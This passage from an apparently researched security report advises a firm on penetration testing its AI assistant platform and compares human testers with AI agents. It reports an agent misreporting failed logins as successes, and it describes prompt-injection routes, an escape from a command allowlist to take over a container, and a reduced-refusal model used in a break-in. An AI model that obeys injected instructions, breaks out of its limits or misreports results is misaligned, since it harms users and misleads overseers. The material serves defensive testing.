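No real test fully meets all five, and doing well on one doesn't make up for falling short on another. For example, thorough repairs do nothing about an endpoint the testers never saw.

### Coverage

Companies leave a lot untested. In TechRadar's *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*, the chief executive of Synack, which sells testing, cites research that companies test only 32% of their attack surface. That figure is uncertain because calculating it requires a complete list of the attack surface, which companies often lack. In Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), 49.4% of the 158 security practitioners surveyed said they test AI systems only when asked.

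Testers also miss flaws inside the agreed scope. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals to test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Together the ten found 49 flaws, but nobody found more than 13. Most of them found the same two, while most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. They had about ten hours each for a large network, so two people with three weeks should cover much more of Brackwater's platform. Still, if only one of them examines the gateway, a clean result there depends heavily on which tester it was.

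AI testing products differ just as much. Carettoni and Trummer compared products from Aikido and XBOW in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* and checked every finding by hand. According to Aikido, its product found 49 real flaws in two open-source applications and XBOW's found 31, with only 3 in common. A company that had bought just one would have missed at least 28 of the 77. Aikido paid for the study. Its product could read the source code while XBOW's worked from outside, which probably explains much of the difference.

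Some gaps come from assumptions about what is already secure. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025 on proprietary AI agent products. Developers had assumed that the cloud servers were secure because ordinary applications already ran on them. In one product, a tool that ran users' Python code kept files on its disk between runs, so one user could have read what another had left behind. The same fault at Brackwater would be session leakage, and the tool's disk might not be on anybody's list of data stores.

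Brackwater can estimate how many flaws its two testers missed by having them test the same endpoints separately for a day. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws, and if that tester also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about 4. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both testers to find, and too high if they look in different places. For the Aikido and XBOW results, this method gives about 506 flaws, which is high mostly because the two products work so differently.

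### CodeWall's claim and Cobalt's survey

CodeWall argues that periodic tests can't match its agent. It says the three consulting firms "almost certainly" run regular penetration tests, and that a two-week test limited to a checklist didn't catch what the agent found. For BCG and Bain this is an assumption, since CodeWall cites no such tests. CodeWall also concedes that any scanner could have flagged the password in Bain's browser code. If testers did miss it, they may never have been asked to look at Pyxis. The case is a good argument for testing more systems more often, which agents make cheaper, but it doesn't show that an agent finds more than a skilled person examining the same system.

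Cobalt's survey seems to support the opposite conclusion. In Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 78% of security teams said that automated tools had missed real flaws, which Cobalt's blog describes as critical. According to Salivio's *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (2026), the 455 respondents work at organisations with more than 500 employees. Support for fully automated testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year, and 47% now prefer to combine automated and human testing.

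The 78% counts a team that remembers one miss in five years the same as a team that sees one every week, so it doesn't measure how often the tools fail. People miss critical flaws too, as the university test showed. It is also unclear whether the 9% of organisations rely entirely on automation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports, or would be happy to, as Help Net Security reports. A scanner that sends fixed requests is also very different from an agent that plans its next step.

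Cobalt has a commercial interest in these survey results because they suit both the human-led tests it sells and the human-supervised AI tests it has sold since July. Cobalt (2026) still recommends human-led testing for AI applications.

### AI agents against professionals

Controlled comparisons are better evidence. Lin and colleagues ran several AI agents on the same network that their ten professionals tested. One was their own ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models and a separate component checks each finding before submitting it. The better version of ARTEMIS cost about $59 an hour and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people, with 9 valid findings out of 11. Another version, at about $18 an hour, also submitted 11 findings, but only 6 were valid.

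The scoring gave extra points for technical difficulty. If it had counted only severity, the person who came fourth overall would have won, and ARTEMIS would still have come second.

The human testers and the ARTEMIS software each missed flaws that the other found. Eight of the ten testers took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page and reported minor faults there instead. The testers gave up on an old server when modern browsers refused to load its page because its encryption was outdated, but ARTEMIS broke in. ARTEMIS also reported successful logins when a server had only sent it back to the sign-in page.

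The models in that study are now old, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a newer comparison from a 72-hour hacking competition. About 73% of 120 AI-agent teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high as the human teams' overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. People supervised the AI teams, so the result is weak evidence of how agents perform alone.

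Competition challenges also have known answers, unlike real applications. Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* reports that the company's agent and human-led tests of business applications each found issues the other missed. Aikido's *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark* says that AI tests of four production applications found broken access controls that people had missed under time pressure. Both companies sell AI testing, but Aikido's result deserves attention because access controls keep Tom out of Ines's chats.

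Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) summarises a review of 111 studies, most of them done in laboratories or on practice systems. Agents often handle one stage of an attack well, then lose track of which password, session or route belongs to which machine. In one benchmark, complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time. In other tests, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo on the university network, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Brackwater should therefore ask for results from real applications, not just laboratory scores, before it buys an agent.

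### What the attackers have

Attackers use agents too. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work. It also lists an extortion attack in July 2026 that a language model ran entirely. Later that month, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by an autonomous agent. OpenAI confirmed that one of its unpublished models was involved, running with reduced refusals during an internal evaluation. Brackwater's testers couldn't have rented that model, so they can't always match an attacker's tools.

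They can make up for some of this with better information. Brackwater's testers have the code, accounts for every role and developers who answer questions, while a stranger starts with none of these. Eykholt and colleagues didn't strictly need such access for their GitHub test, but say it sped up the work.

Brackwater should use both people and agents. An agent can try every endpoint from every role overnight, and people can spend the day combining weaknesses and checking the agent's findings. If Brackwater uses agents to review code, it should run more than one model. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, four models reviewed two codebases and together reported 53 categories of flaw, but only two of those categories appeared in all four models' results. SRLabs counted categories without confirming that each was a real flaw.

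According to IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026), 98% of testers in another Cobalt survey use AI at least a little, but only 2% would let it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. At the university, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them. The review of 111 studies recommends that the model carrying out an action should not also decide whether the action worked. It also recommends recording where an agent found each password and which systems the agent may try it on. Such a record would help keep a test of Brackwater from spreading to vendor B.

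### Weaknesses that don't show

A test can miss a real weakness if it makes too few attempts, as with the 60 failed injections, or the wrong kind. Eykholt and colleagues tested, among other products, an assistant for fixing bugs in code stored on GitHub. It could run commands from an approved list, and the developers had banned those they considered dangerous. A tester who tried only banned commands could have seen a hundred refusals and reported that the restriction worked. The IBM researchers found that two approved commands could start other programs. They used this to take control of the assistant's container, from which they could reach copies of other customers' code.

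A tester may also have the skill to exploit a flaw but never notice it. Lin and colleagues took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and ran ARTEMIS again with five levels of hint. It found each flaw at least once, so it had the necessary skill. But it needed the most detailed hint to find one of them, a SQL injection. With a vaguer hint, it submitted six findings but missed the injection. The researchers think it moved on after finding other problems on the same machine.

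A long list of minor findings is therefore weak evidence that the testers would have found a serious one. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*, an opinion piece in favour of AI testing, says testers who find little sometimes exaggerate small issues to give the client something to fix.

Brackwater can check its testers by planting known flaws in the test copy. For example, one endpoint might not check who owns a conversation, one cached page might lack the user's number, and one failover rule might send medical reports to vendor C. If the testers find only one of five planted flaws, Brackwater shouldn't put much trust in the clean parts of their report. Finding all five would be encouraging, but the developers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Someone outside the test team has to keep a list of the planted flaws and confirm that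 they are all gone before launch.

### A platform that keeps changing

A report describes the platform on the days of the test, but some later changes don't affect its results. Moving a button, for example, doesn't reopen an endpoint that the testers found closed. The same opinion piece therefore goes too far in saying that a penetration test is out of date immediately if a company updates its systems every day. Brackwater needs to know which results a particular change could affect.

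Vendor B may replace its model without changing the name, or alter the filters around it. The new model might follow instructions in an email that the old one ignored, so the injection results are no longer reliable. The checks on who may open conversation 48211 still hold because they don't involve the model. Brackwater can reduce surprises by asking for a fixed model version where a vendor offers one, but vendors eventually retire old versions.

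Staff add documents every day, and most of these don't require a new test. The testers already assumed that anyone might send a hostile email to the claims mailbox, so one more email changes little. A new folder of salary reviews does require one, because an attacker who could previously use an injection to steal only claims data might now reach salary data too.

A small edit to the system prompt can matter as much as a new feature. Suppose an administrator adds "follow the steps in any document the user asks about" because staff complain that the assistant ignores the claims manual. The assistant may then follow the contractor's instructions too. Repairs also change the platform, so the version Brackwater launches always differs a little from the one the testers first examined.

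The following triggers are a judgement for a platform like Brackwater's.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, version or vendor | Injection on every route to a tool, with old attacks and new ones. For a new vendor, also failover and deletion |
| System prompt or tool description | The saved injection attacks, and whether staff can still do their work |
| New tool, or more power for an existing one | Every chain from outside text to that tool, before anyone can use it |
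| New document source, or new people who can write to one | Permissions from two accounts, and injection through that source |
| New endpoint, cache or memory feature | The two-account test, including under load |
| Change to sign-in, roles or groups | Access between accounts in every role |
| New gateway version or routing rule | Simulated outages, key permissions and a capture of outgoing traffic |
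| Published flaw in a component | Whether Brackwater runs the affected version, and whether anyone used the flaw before the repair |
| A year without any of these | The whole platform, with different testers |

The last row is there because attackers improve even if the platform stays the same.

Scripts can do much of this testing. If Brackwater runs 30 saved injection attempts every night and a model update raises their success rate from zero to 8%, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed on the first night. The scripts wouldn't catch an attack that isn't on the list, so a new tool still needs people to test it.

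### Releasing in stages

Brackwater can limit the damage from whatever the testers missed by starting with 50 claims handlers. But if the search index contains every department's documents from the first day, a permission fault could expose them all to those 50 people. The first stage should therefore include only claims documents and leave out the email tool. Each later stage can add users, data or a tool, preferably one at a time so that the developers can tell what caused a new problem.

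A first month without incidents doesn't prove the next stage is safe. If 50 people each send 20 requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 will appear about once in 100 days. With 5,000 people, it will appear about once a day.

Ordinary monitoring may also miss an attack. In the IBM tests, the agents' actions came from trusted internal services, so the existing systems didn't flag them. The agents' steps weren't always in the logs either. Brackwater should set alarms for events that should never happen, such as a planted claim number appearing in the wrong person's answer, an email going to an outside address that nobody approved, or a medical report being sent to vendor C. Someone must have the authority to switch off the affected tool at night without calling a meeting.

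### Repairs and Cobalt's data

Cobalt also has the most detailed figures on repairs. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests, done at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, and a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners. According to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, an outside firm ran the survey, and Cobalt removed identifying details from the test data before Cyentia analysed it. The independent analysis is reassuring, but the test data covers only Cobalt's customers.

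The table combines these figures with the later survey of 455 people and with Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025).

| Figure | 2025 report | 2026 reports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of findings in AI tests | 32% | 32% | Test data |
| High-risk share of findings overall | – | 12% | Test data |
| Serious AI findings resolved | 21% | 38.4% | Test data |
| Typical repair time for those resolved | 19 days | 36 days | Test data |
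| Prompt injection's share of AI findings | 11.5% (tests in 2024) | 37.6% | Test data |
| Teams that saw automated tools miss critical flaws | – | 78% | Survey |
| Support for fully automated testing | 29% | 9% | Survey |
| Executives who say their company consistently meets repair deadlines | – | 57% | Survey |
| Practitioners who say the same | – | 15% | Survey |

The 32% is a share of findings, not of applications, so it doesn't show that AI applications have more serious flaws than other software. Suppose testers find 3 serious flaws in an AI application and 3 in an ordinary one, but also record 6 minor flaws in the first and 22 in the second. Serious flaws then make up 33% of findings in the first and 12% in the second, although both applications have 3. Cobalt's 2025 report also doesn't give the number of AI tests, only that they are a subset of more than 16,000 tests, so readers can't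 calculate a margin of error.

Prompt injection's rise to 37.6% in Cobalt's AI tests may mean that more platforms are vulnerable, or that testers now look for it more. In 2024 the most common finding in those tests was SQL injection, at 19.4%. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* gives prompt injection a severity figure of 34.4%, apparently the share that testers rated high risk. That is close to the 32% for all AI findings, so prompt injection stands out more for its frequency than its severity.

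Cobalt reports that companies fix 38.4% of serious AI findings. That leaves about 1.6 open for every one fixed, rather than the two Cobalt states, but it is still poor compared with the 77.3% resolved for APIs.

The rise from 19 to 36 days is harder to interpret. The figure is a median in Cobalt's blog but a mean in its 2025 report and in Infosecurity Magazine. Cobalt argues that the increase is a good sign because companies used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on harder ones. Fixing harder flaws can raise the median even if the easy repairs are as fast as before. For example, if a company fixes two flaws in 15 and 23 days, the median is 19. If it fixes four the next year, in 15, 23, 49 and 80 days, the median is 36.

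The same increase would appear if every repair had become slower. The median can't distinguish the two explanations because it leaves out flaws that are still open. Cyentia's half-life, the time a company takes to fix half of its high-risk findings, is more informative. Across all kinds of software, the top performers take 10 days and the slowest tenth take 249. Cobalt's customers as a group have resolved only 38.4% of their serious AI findings, so they haven't reached the halfway point.

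Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, says the low resolution rate is largely due to flaws in the models, which customers often can't fix. He recommends blocking a vulnerable model's access to data instead of waiting for the vendor. A finding that Brackwater assigns to vendor B's model might stay open for years, even though the developer of the email tool could close it in a week.

Cobalt's Joe Brinkley told Help Net Security that a leader's dashboard may show repairs on schedule while engineers face a large backlog of alerts, many of which may not be exploitable. This gap between what executives and practitioners see could mislead whoever signs the launch decision, so the head of claims should ask for the testers' own retest results.

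Brackwater's plan leaves about two weeks for repairs. If its developers work at the pace of Cobalt's customers, most of the serious AI findings they eventually fix will still be open on launch day, so the head of claims should expect to launch without some of the features.
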